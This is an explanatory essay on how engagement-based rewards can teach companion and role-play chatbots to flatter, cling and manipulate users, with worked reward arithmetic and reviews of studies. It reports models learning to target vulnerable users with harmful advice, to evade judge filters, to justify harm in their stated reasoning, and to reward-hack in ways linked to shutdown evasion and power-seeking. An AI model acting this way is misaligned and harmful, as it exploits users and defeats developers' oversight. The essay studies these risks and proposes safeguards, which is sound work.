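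- In advice about risky choices, users were unsure whether to try something like smoking. Those who did it had a good time and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic.
- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

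Users probably wouldn't all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users rated the model sensibly, but a minority, whose background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly for harmful support. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't state that these users were gullible.

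An invented example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose sensible advice earns an average rating of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.3 from vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.9. The average ratings are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sensible advice for everyone:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.790\\
\text{encouragement for everyone:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.116\\
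\text{encouragement for the vulnerable only:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.802
\end{aligned}
$$

The targeted policy scores highest if it can tell the groups apart. The average rises by only 0.012, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of what happened to the 2%.

### Safety training and judge filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

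In the second, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. The researchers compared a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

In the booking tasks, filtering led the model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steer users away from booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political chats, the judge could recognise most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned from borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

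The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, and the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a developer who read it for signs of bad intent would mostly have found concern for the user's wellbeing.

The effect of longer conversations is still an open question. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a bond that forms over a month of evening conversations with Maren.

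Direct replications on recent models are hard to find. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the related problem of language models that compete for audiences. Current models have had far more safety training than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which might make harmful replies too rare for training to reinforce. They are also better at inferring what a user is like, which would make targeting easier. The 2024 results don't show which effect would be larger.

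### Hearts from real users

Han and colleagues provide evidence from real users, although their model learned much milder behaviour. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but weighted the reward for hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone.

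Optimising too hard for heart reactions also produced reward hacking. The model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. This is a trick for earning hearts, but it isn't manipulative and doesn't prolong the conversation.

### When something does offset the gain

The rewards for helpfulness and safety probably counteracted such habits to some extent. But both scores fell when the researchers added the reward for hearts, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so earning hearts sometimes conflicted with safety.

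Whether an offset works depends on its size. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a quality score and a user rating, with weights $w_q$ and $w_u$. If flattery lowers quality by $\Delta q$ and raises the rating by $\Delta u$, it increases the total reward when

$$w_u\,\Delta u > w_q\,\Delta q$$

If quality has a weight of 1 and the user's rating has a weight of 0.2, a flattering reply that loses 0.1 in quality and gains 0.3 in rating gets a lower total reward, because the higher rating adds only 0.06. If the developer doubles the rating weight to 0.4, the higher rating adds 0.12 and the flattering reply gets a higher total reward. The same happens at the original weight with a user who craves approval and whose rating rises by 0.6. A quality penalty that is large enough to offset flattery for the average user can be too small for the users who respond to it most strongly.

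Something like the first of these changes may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

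The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), another summary of the New York Times investigation, gives a harsher account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was too eager to validate users, and the company overruled the team after tests showed people were more likely to return.

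OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The episode is still the best public example of the whole argument in a real product. It also shows that the fourth premise is stricter than necessary. GPT-4o's reward contained something that held flattery back, but the argument holds as long as flattery gains more reward than it loses.

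### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

*PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with human and simulated users. Humans were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, and became only slightly more so as the conversation went on. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first response. A policy trained on such users probably meets less resistance than it would from people, and may learn that almost any flattery works.

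This makes the results of Williams and colleagues a weaker estimate of how fast or how far a deployed model would go wrong. It matters less for the targeting result, which requires only that a few real users reward harmful support. Conversations from the 19 people in the study of delusional conversations suggest that some users do respond to extravagant validation, though we can't tell from the logs what a training program would have learned from them. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were correct.

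Evidence for the most extreme behaviour, such as encouraging drug use to win approval, still comes only from simulations. There is good reason not to test this on real people, since the experiment would have to expose vulnerable users to a model as it learned to exploit them.

### Could the manipulation come from somewhere else?

A character's clingy reply to a goodbye could have many causes. Language models learn from novels and films in which lovers beg each other to stay. On Character.ai and similar apps, users write the characters, and some users want a jealous boyfriend. The audit picked popular characters at random, so a reply in which the character grabs the user's arm may have been faithful role-play. A company could also instruct its characters to discourage people from leaving.

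The audit can't separate these explanations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the absence of such manipulation in Flourish that it is a design choice and not an unavoidable part of AI companionship. That seems right, but the choice might lie in the prompt, the characters or the reward. Chai, which had publicly described selecting replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps with any manipulation. This makes it harder to treat the audit as evidence about training, though Chai's methods may have changed since 2023.

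Chu and colleagues took a more systematic approach, applying inverse reinforcement learning to about 47,000 turns of conversation. This method works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They found clear differences between products. When users were distressed, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask questions and stay present. But they stress that the method can't recover the objective a company trained on. For example, Maren's transcripts could be identical whether she learned to cling because it kept people talking or clings because her profile calls her clingy.

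Researchers have to train versions of the same model with and without the reward to show that the reward is responsible. Han and colleagues did this with real users and found a bubblier tone and a farewell trick. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated approval, compared it before and after training, and found manipulation. No published experiment has yet rewarded a model for engagement with real users and measured manipulation as the outcome.

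The objection therefore means that a chatbot's manipulative behaviour doesn't show it was trained with an engagement reward, though we can still predict that such a reward would make manipulation more common. If a model already writes clingy farewells because its training data contained many of them, optimising for engagement would take less exploration to find them.

### Perhaps users value what keeps them

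People often return to a story because it's good, and some of them want approval. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. People dealing with trauma, isolation or mental illness often sought affirming replies and found them helpful. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy altogether might be a mistake. Other users found the praise irritating, or tested the chatbot with bad business ideas, which it approved.

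In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, with smaller groups keeping diaries and joining later discussions. Participants described benefits such as an immediate answer at any hour and a listener who didn't judge them. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

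So not every returning user is a victim. Someone who asks Lord Ambrose for an hour of flattery, and knows it is flattery, gets what she wants. And much of what the lonely users valued was warmth, which a chatbot can offer without changing its judgement of what they did.

But a user can value a conversation without valuing everything that prolongs it. Jessie's hint kept people longer without making the prospect of staying more enjoyable, and most of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. People may also want something only because they lack alternatives. Vecchione and colleagues found that people often turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much or because they didn't want to burden their friends. One participant, who mainly talked through difficult feelings with a chatbot, wished for a person to talk to instead and wouldn't have wanted anyone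 else to be in the same position.

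## Rewarding a story that continues, and the goals this may teach

A clingy farewell affects one evening, but a reward based on what happens over many turns could teach a policy something more lasting. People often describe this as the policy acquiring a goal. "Goal" can mean three different things here.

Maren's goal is to keep the lamp dark for the navy. This goal comes from her profile, so a writer could remove it by editing the profile. The story may have a plot goal, such as getting the cutter's crew ashore by the end of the chapter, and a narrator can move towards it through characters who want the opposite. The policy may have a learned tendency, which is an effect its replies keep having on the user or the world because training made such replies more likely. Calling this tendency a goal doesn't require the model to want anything. If users are still typing at one in the morning, night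 after night, such a tendency may be the reason.

A character's goals can differ from those of the policy that writes her. Maren can spend a whole chapter plotting to burn down a naval dockyard while the policy is only writing a good chapter, and a policy that reliably persuades users to stay up late can do so through a gentle character who wishes nobody harm. Transcripts from one character may not show whether a goal is hers or the policy's, since a lonely lighthouse keeper has her own reasons to want company. Comparing different characters helps. If Maren, a pirate and a detective all find a reason why the user can't leave yet, their profiles probably don't explain it.

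### An ending against a cliffhanger

Whether a reward teaches a policy to keep stories going depends partly on the reward's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts. Suppose Maren can either end the story satisfyingly or create a cliffhanger by having someone knock at the lighthouse door just as the user is about to go. The ending earns 2 now and leaves a 50% chance of each further turn. The cliffhanger earns 0 now and leaves a 90% chance. Each further turn earns 1.

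If the reward counts only one turn ahead, the ending is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the cliffhanger 0.9. To count all later turns, developers usually apply a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each turn count for less than the one before. If a reply earns $r$ now, the chance of each further turn is $p$, and the next turn counts in full, the total is

$$r + p + \gamma p^2 + \gamma^2 p^3 + \dots = r + \frac{p}{1 - \gamma p}$$

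With a discount factor of 0.9, the ending is worth 2 + 0.5/0.55, or about 2.9, and the cliffhanger 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7.

| What the reward counts | Ending | Cliffhanger |
|---|---|---|
| One turn ahead | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| Three turns ahead, no discount | 2.88 | 2.44 |
| Four turns ahead, no discount | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| All later turns, discount factor 0.9 | 2.91 | 4.74 |
| All later turns, no discount | 3.00 | 9.00 |

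The replies and the user are the same in every row, so which reply training would reinforce depends only on the horizon. When all later turns count, the cliffhanger scores higher at any discount factor above about 0.75.

The example favours the cliffhanger because it assumes that the 90% holds however often Maren uses the trick. If users learn that her knocks at the door never lead anywhere and the chance drops to 70%, the cliffhanger is worth only 1.9 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the ending again has the higher value.

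### The same formula can reward speed

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, used this kind of arithmetic to train small models over whole conversations with simulated users. The tasks included planning a trip and working out the hidden twist in a puzzle story. One of their methods gives each turn its reward-to-go, which is its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns. If $r_j$ is the reward on turn $j$ and the conversation has $T$ turns, the reward-to-go on turn $t$ is

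$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

Suppose a question on turn 1 earns nothing but leads to a reward of 1 on turn 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the question gets 0.81. A knock at the lighthouse door could get credit for later messages in the same way. This calculation starts discounting one turn earlier than the example above, so the cliffhanger would score higher by 4.3 to 2.8 instead of 4.7 to 2.9.

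Qian and colleagues also used the reward-to-go from the first turn as the score for a whole conversation. Their rewards measured progress on the task, so the discount favoured models that made progress early. At a discount factor of 0.9, solving a puzzle worth 1 on turn 2 earns 0.9, while solving it on turn 8 earns only 0.48. The larger of their two models, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.565 across eight tests when trained with this score and 0.508 when trained with the plain sum of rewards. On a measure that weighted early progress more heavily, it scored 0.65 with the discounted score and 0.45 with the plain sum.

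A long horizon therefore doesn't by itself teach a model to drag out conversations. Whether the model learns to do so depends on what the developer rewards. If the reward is 1 for every turn the user stays, the same formula gives a two-turn conversation 1.9 and an eight-turn conversation 5.7.

### When it pays to change the user

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed. With a longer horizon, a policy can also gain by changing them, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences. Their model adds a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the system's actions change it. If the person judges each step in the state they are in at that moment, the total reward over $H$ steps is

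$$R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H)$$

where $a_1$ is the system's first action and $R_{\theta_1}(a_1)$ is the value the person gives it in their state at that moment. (The full formula also lets this value depend on the situation.) Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come close to this, since a click reflects what the user wants at the time of the click. The same could be true of a reward for replying to Maren.

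In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system gets a reward of −100 for the first one it shows him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gets +100 for each one after that. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is to convert him.

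They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible states and no way back to the first. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change, because the repeated gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss. Suppose a user likes short, finished stories. If steering him towards endless sagas loses 50 points in goodwill but then earns an extra half point per turn, the gain makes up for the loss after 100 turns. The theorem applies to optimal policies, though, and a real training run might never find one.

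In simulations, the policies that targeted vulnerable users exploited people who already rewarded harmful support. A policy optimised over a long horizon could gain by leading more people to reward such support.

Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy. According to Carroll and colleagues, a short horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and gives influence less time to raise the reward, but it also leaves out long-term harms. Clickbait raises engagement today and erodes trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will keep recommending it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, a policy rewarded only for the next message would keep using Maren's unexplained knocks after a policy with a longer horizon had stopped.

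Some changes of taste are welcome, which makes the problem harder. A user who found slow drama dull until he met Maren has also changed in a way that makes later turns earn more reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about Bob, with the same numbers, can make the influence seem desirable. Judging everything by the user's original preferences would discourage such growth. It can also go wrong in other ways, as in an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, where a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet and an assistant acting on that ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to dislike.

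They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either allows influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical. Under the overly cautious ones, doing nothing is sometimes the only acceptable policy.

### Most narrative rewards judge one reply

These arguments may have little to do with how developers train characters. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the usual setup for language models, in which an episode, the stretch of behaviour that earns a reward, is a single response. A judge that scores Maren's reply for coherence doesn't reward her for tomorrow's conversation, so GRPO doesn't favour the cliffhanger unless the judge happens to score cliffhangers higher.

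For rewards based on coherence or character, this objection is largely right. Engagement rewards are different because the score can be a prediction about later turns. One of Chai's reward models predicted whether the user would send at least two more messages. In the lighthouse example, the chance of that is 0.5², or 25%, after the ending and 0.9², or 81%, after the cliffhanger. A policy trained on single replies would still learn to prefer the cliffhanger, because the label already depends on whether the user sends later messages.

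Some developers also train over whole conversations, usually with simulated users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that these users can overstate how well an agent does with real people. On a test of assistants that use tools, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when leading language models played the users. If simulated users are also more patient with stories than real people are, a policy trained on them could learn to keep repeating a device, such as an unexplained knock, after real people would have lost interest.

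### A horizon added from outside

A company that keeps whichever version of Maren brings the most users back after 30 days is also optimising over a long horizon, even if each reward in training was for a single reply.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the mechanism in a simple game. A player can cooperate or defect on each turn. Defecting earns an extra 0.5 now but lowers the reward on the next turn by 1. The learners had a discount factor of 0, so only the current turn's reward counted and they should always have defected. With ordinary training, they almost always learned to do so.

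The researchers then trained a group of learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, giving up reward on the current turn for more on the next. The rewards and discount factor hadn't changed, but selection had favoured learners that were doing well because of their own earlier moves. Cooperation happened more often with larger groups and more frequent selection.

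Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how well the articles suited them. A recommender's score for predicting clicks can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. When the researchers added selection between recommenders, the recommenders reached higher accuracy sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't show how strong they are in real apps.

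A story app could change its audience in a similar way without changing anyone's tastes. Users who like endings would finish their stories and leave, while those who want company every night would stay and supply most of the logs used to train the next reward model. MiniMax's cycle of releasing a model, collecting new signals and training again could amplify this shift, although its grouping of annotators and its quality filter might counteract it.

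Selection between versions probably exerts only weak pressure at any one release. Companies compare a handful of versions over weeks, while the effect in Krueger and colleagues' game grew with the number of learners and the frequency of selection. The versions must also differ in how they treat departing users for selection to change that behaviour. The pressure could still add up over many releases if each new version inherits its predecessor's behaviour.

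### Games in which harm pays

A policy's tendency to keep people talking is fairly narrow. Some researchers worry that a policy rewarded for making progress in a story could learn a broader tendency to lie, hurt others and seek power whenever doing so helps.

The best-known evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The player chooses actions from a menu, and each choice has labels for harms such as deception, manipulation and killing. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that in the original study, agents trained without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

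In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate agent for each of ten of these games. In the table, 100 is the level of an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Manipulation | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game points only | 29.7% | 162 | 167 | 164 |
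| Trained on points, with a penalty for choices that look harmful | 27.7% | 106 | 105 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted with the goals | 12.8% | 104 | 100 | 101 |

Training on points more than doubled the score and raised violations by 62%. The totals cover whole games, so part of that increase might only be because a successful agent plays for longer and has more chances to do harm. But the agent trained with a penalty kept 93% of the points and committed few more violations than random play, so most of the extra harm was unnecessary for winning. The points-only agent was not penalised for it.

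All this harm is done to fictional characters. One of the ten games is *Undercover Agent*, where the role presumably involves deception. An agent that lies to a guard in that game is pursuing its character's goal in a way the game rewards, and it can't manipulate the reader because it can only choose from a menu. The reward was also game points, which don't measure how good the story is. MACHIAVELLI supports the claim that rewarding progress towards a goal makes harmful means more common when those means increase the reward. It provides no direct evidence about how a story-trained policy would treat users.

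### Does reward hacking spread?

A habit that a model learns in stories might spread to other situations. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Studies of whether reward hacking has this effect have produced mixed results.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, the study closest to narrative rewards, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of harmless tricks for getting a high score. One prompt asks for a thank-you note and reveals that the grader will count phrases like "grateful". Stuffing the note with these phrases is much like mentioning Maren's drowned brother in every reply. After training, the models also hacked other tasks, and some showed more serious misconduct, such as evading shutdown or encouraging users to poison their husbands.

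Taylor and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models learned by imitating written examples instead of by trial and error against a reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder result for GPT-4o after similar training on hacks in coding tasks. The model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but an internal feature the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active.

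Reinforcement learning is closer to how narrative rewards work. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated tests. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Most of these models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a small Olmo model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, mostly because it misbehaved 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B also learned to cheat when the prompts described the possible hacks, but its other misconduct barely increased.

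In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model with firm good values would resist a bad reward. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a written account of an assistant's moral character with rules against causing harm and gaming tests. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

After 60 training steps, the model with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without it. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. The model with the constitution had also learned to argue that the rules didn't apply, which it did in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. The paper's title comes from one such argument, about a home-made knife.

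However, the models' learned behaviour did not generalise far. The model without the constitution became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests rewritten as code, but barely more willing to answer those written in plain words or as a scene in a story.

If narrative rewards work similarly, training could still teach Maren to delay goodbyes, even with a kind profile and a well-behaved underlying model. The policy might even generate a kind reason for the delay, such as that the user sounded sad. But the habit would probably appear mainly in conversations like those it was trained on. These are inferences from studies of maths problems and coding tasks, none of which used a narrative reward.

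No published experiment has trained a role-playing policy to keep a story going and then checked whether it also delays users in other settings, or whether users' tastes change after months of talking to it. No one has tested whether a policy that pads its replies with sighs and tragic backstory becomes more likely to cheat on coding tasks or lie to users, either.

Researchers could test the question about delay without real users. They could train two copies of a model on the same stories, rewarding one for the quality of each reply and the other for the number of turns that follow. They could then give both copies new characters to play and tasks with no story, such as booking a ferry. If the second copy takes twelve messages to make a booking that the first completes in three, it has learned to prolong conversations in general. If it stalls only when it plays a character, the habit is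 limited to fiction.

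## Reward designs and rules meant to limit these effects

Suppose a user tells Maren that he has to go to bed, and the policy generates two replies. In reply A, she wishes him goodnight and promises to keep watch. In reply B, she begs him not to leave her alone with the sea that took her brother. The reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for coherence, 0.3 for character consistency and 0.4 for engagement. Both replies score 0.8 for coherence and 0.8 for consistency. A scores only 0.5 for engagement and B scores 0.9, because users are more likely to answer a plea than a goodnight:

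$$
\begin{aligned}
R_A &= 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68\\
R_B &= 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.84
\end{aligned}
$$

Training would reinforce B. RAPO and CPO wouldn't prevent this, because they make the scoring or its use more precise, and the problem here is what the score rewards.

### Penalties and vetoes

A developer can subtract points for pressure, limit how much engagement counts, or rule out pressuring replies altogether, which is a veto.

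| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.68 | 0.84 | B |
| Penalty of 0.1 for pressure | 0.68 | 0.74 | B |
| Engagement counts only up to 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | B |
| Both the penalty and the cap | 0.68 | 0.62 | A |
| Veto | 0.68 | ruled out | A |

The penalty of 0.1 is too small because B gains 0.16 from engagement. With a lonely user, A might score 0.2 for engagement and B 1.0, which would raise the gain to 0.32. Engagement can never add more than 0.4, so any penalty above 0.4 is enough if the replies are otherwise equal. If B is also better written, the penalty has to be larger, and only a penalty above 1, which is in practice a veto, outweighs every possible advantage.

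A veto also still applies when the reward weights change. For example, the reward for user ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o couldn't have outweighed a veto on flattery.

In best-of-N selection, the software discards the vetoed replies and needs a fallback, such as a plain goodnight, in case it discards them all. GRPO is more awkward because even a vetoed reply needs a reward. If three acceptable replies get 0.68, 0.64 and 0.60 and the vetoed one gets 0, the advantages are about +0.72, +0.57, +0.43 and −1.72. If the developer sets the vetoed reply to −10 as a precaution, the advantages of the three acceptable replies become about +0.59, +0.58 and +0.57. The policy still learns to avoid pressure, but hardly learns which of the other replies is best. If all four replies are vetoed, the policy learns nothing from them because their rewards are the same.

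The main drawback of a veto is that it needs a detector. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 replies pressure the user, and the detector catches 90% of these but flags 5% of the harmless ones. The veto will block 18 pressuring replies and 49 harmless ones. If many of the 49 are sad scenes, the policy will learn to avoid sadness. A detector that doesn't account for the story would also flag a jealous prince who begs another character to stay, although nobody is pressuring the user.

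Each of the two pressuring replies that the detector misses keeps its score of 0.84. In a group with three ordinary replies at 0.68, it gets an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO reinforces the kind of pressure that the detector can't recognise. In the closest experiment, by Williams and colleagues, a filter stopped false claims about bookings, but the resulting policy steered users away from booking. A detector for farewells could similarly miss Jessie's hint that she had one more thing to say, because it looks like ordinary storytelling.

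### Caps, endings and short horizons

The cap in the table isn't enough on its own because reply A scores below it. At a cap of 0.5, the two replies would tie. A cap therefore has to be no higher than the score a good, unpressured reply normally gets, which isn't high for a goodnight.

Chai's labels already included a kind of cap. A reply got the same label whether the user sent two more messages or 200, so no single reply got a better label for keeping the user talking all night. But a hint like Jessie's would still often get that label. No published experiment has trained the same character with and without a cap and compared how many replies were manipulative.

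Another option is to replace the engagement score, once the user says goodbye, with an equally weighted score for ending the scene well. If A gets 0.9 on this score and B gets 0.2, the totals are 0.84 and 0.56. This would remove the engagement incentive at the point where De Freitas and colleagues found so much pressure. It would have no effect on the large majority of conversations, in which the user never says goodbye, and a policy could learn to apply the pressure earlier.

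Some existing rewards already favour endings. RLVER gives the maximum reward when a simulated user leaves fully satisfied, and Liu and colleagues rewarded stories for reaching a new balance. Neither study tested whether this made a model less likely to keep people from leaving. A carelessly designed reward for endings would also encourage a model to end stories too early, for example by having Maren sink the cutter on the third turn to earn the reward for a moving farewell.

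Scoring only the next turn or two removes the reward for slowly changing a user's tastes, and in the lighthouse example the ending then scores higher than the cliffhanger. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate users in conversations of one or two turns. A plea or a hint takes effect in the user's next message, so even the shortest scoring horizon rewards it.

### Asking again the next morning

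A developer could also ask the user the next day whether the evening was time well spent. Someone who stayed because Maren begged might say no. Unlike a count of messages, this question allows a ten-minute conversation to score well if the user finished a wonderful story.

A single survey answer about a whole evening is hard to train on because it gives every reply the same credit. If the agent wrote 60 replies, a clingy farewell is rewarded as much as the good scenes. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. If the app asks 1,000 users, 5% answer and 2% are especially vulnerable, the developer can expect one answer from a vulnerable user, assuming they respond at the same rate as everyone else.

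Users also answer after the conversation, when it may already have changed their judgment. Like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, a user who has come to depend on Maren may sincerely approve of what changed him and say that every evening with her was well spent. Asking later corrects for politeness and momentary curiosity better than for dependence.

There is not even a basic comparison of further messages with later regret for Jessie's farewells, and no published experiment has trained a companion character on next-day answers.

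### Testing on the users most at risk

An average score can hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and colleagues measured vulnerable users separately, which let them see that their model targeted 2% of users. A developer can do the same before release and require an acceptable result in every group instead of a good overall score.

Showing that harmful replies are rare takes many test conversations. If none of $n$ independent conversations contains a harmful reply, the true rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% among vulnerable users therefore takes about 300 conversations with them, all free of harmful replies. If only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, the developer would need about 15,000 conversations to get those 300, so it makes sense to simulate vulnerable users deliberately.

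This is the only one of these designs with direct experimental support, and that support comes from the same kind of simulated users the test would use. Simulated users give in to flattery more easily than people do, so they are likely to raise false alarms. They may also lack weaknesses that real people have but nobody thought to include in their descriptions. If the developer also trains the policy on the test users, the next test needs new ones, because the policy can learn to behave well only with the users it was trained on.

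### What developers say they want

Just over three months after it began withdrawing the flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It writes that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It considers less time in the product to often be a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness, so that it relies less on whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

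In the same statement, OpenAI writes that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable sign for a tool that explains lab results, but when someone talks to a chatbot every night because he has nobody else, his frequent returns could reflect either usefulness or dependence. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gives return rates when choosing between two versions of a model.

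In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person for what they add to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

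Endorsement on reflection is close to what the next-morning question is meant to measure. As a written principle, it can apply to every reply without a survey, but Claude has to guess what the user would endorse. A conflicting reward can also override a principle, as it eventually did in the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues. Their model was much smaller than Claude and had a different constitution, so the result doesn't show how Claude would respond, but it is a reason to check the rewards as well as the principles.

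Companion companies argue the opposite, that engagement is evidence of value. MiniMax reports that even its niche characters keep loyal groups of users, who return for a character's particular quirks. A model trained to please the average user would lose these quirks. This is a good argument against relying on a general rubric, since users who return to an odd character know something about it that a judge doesn't. Zhu and colleagues found that a general rubric can do no better than chance at predicting what an individual enjoys.

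MiniMax distinguishes instant gratification from long-term connection. It attributes lasting retention to a stable emotional connection with the character, and describes its approach as continually deepening emotional bonds while adding new stimuli. It also says companions should understand users without taking over their agency. Yet a deeper bond can come from better stories or from greater dependence, and retention rises either way. Retention figures measure whether people come back, but not whether they would choose to if leaving were easier.

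### Laws about notices and crises

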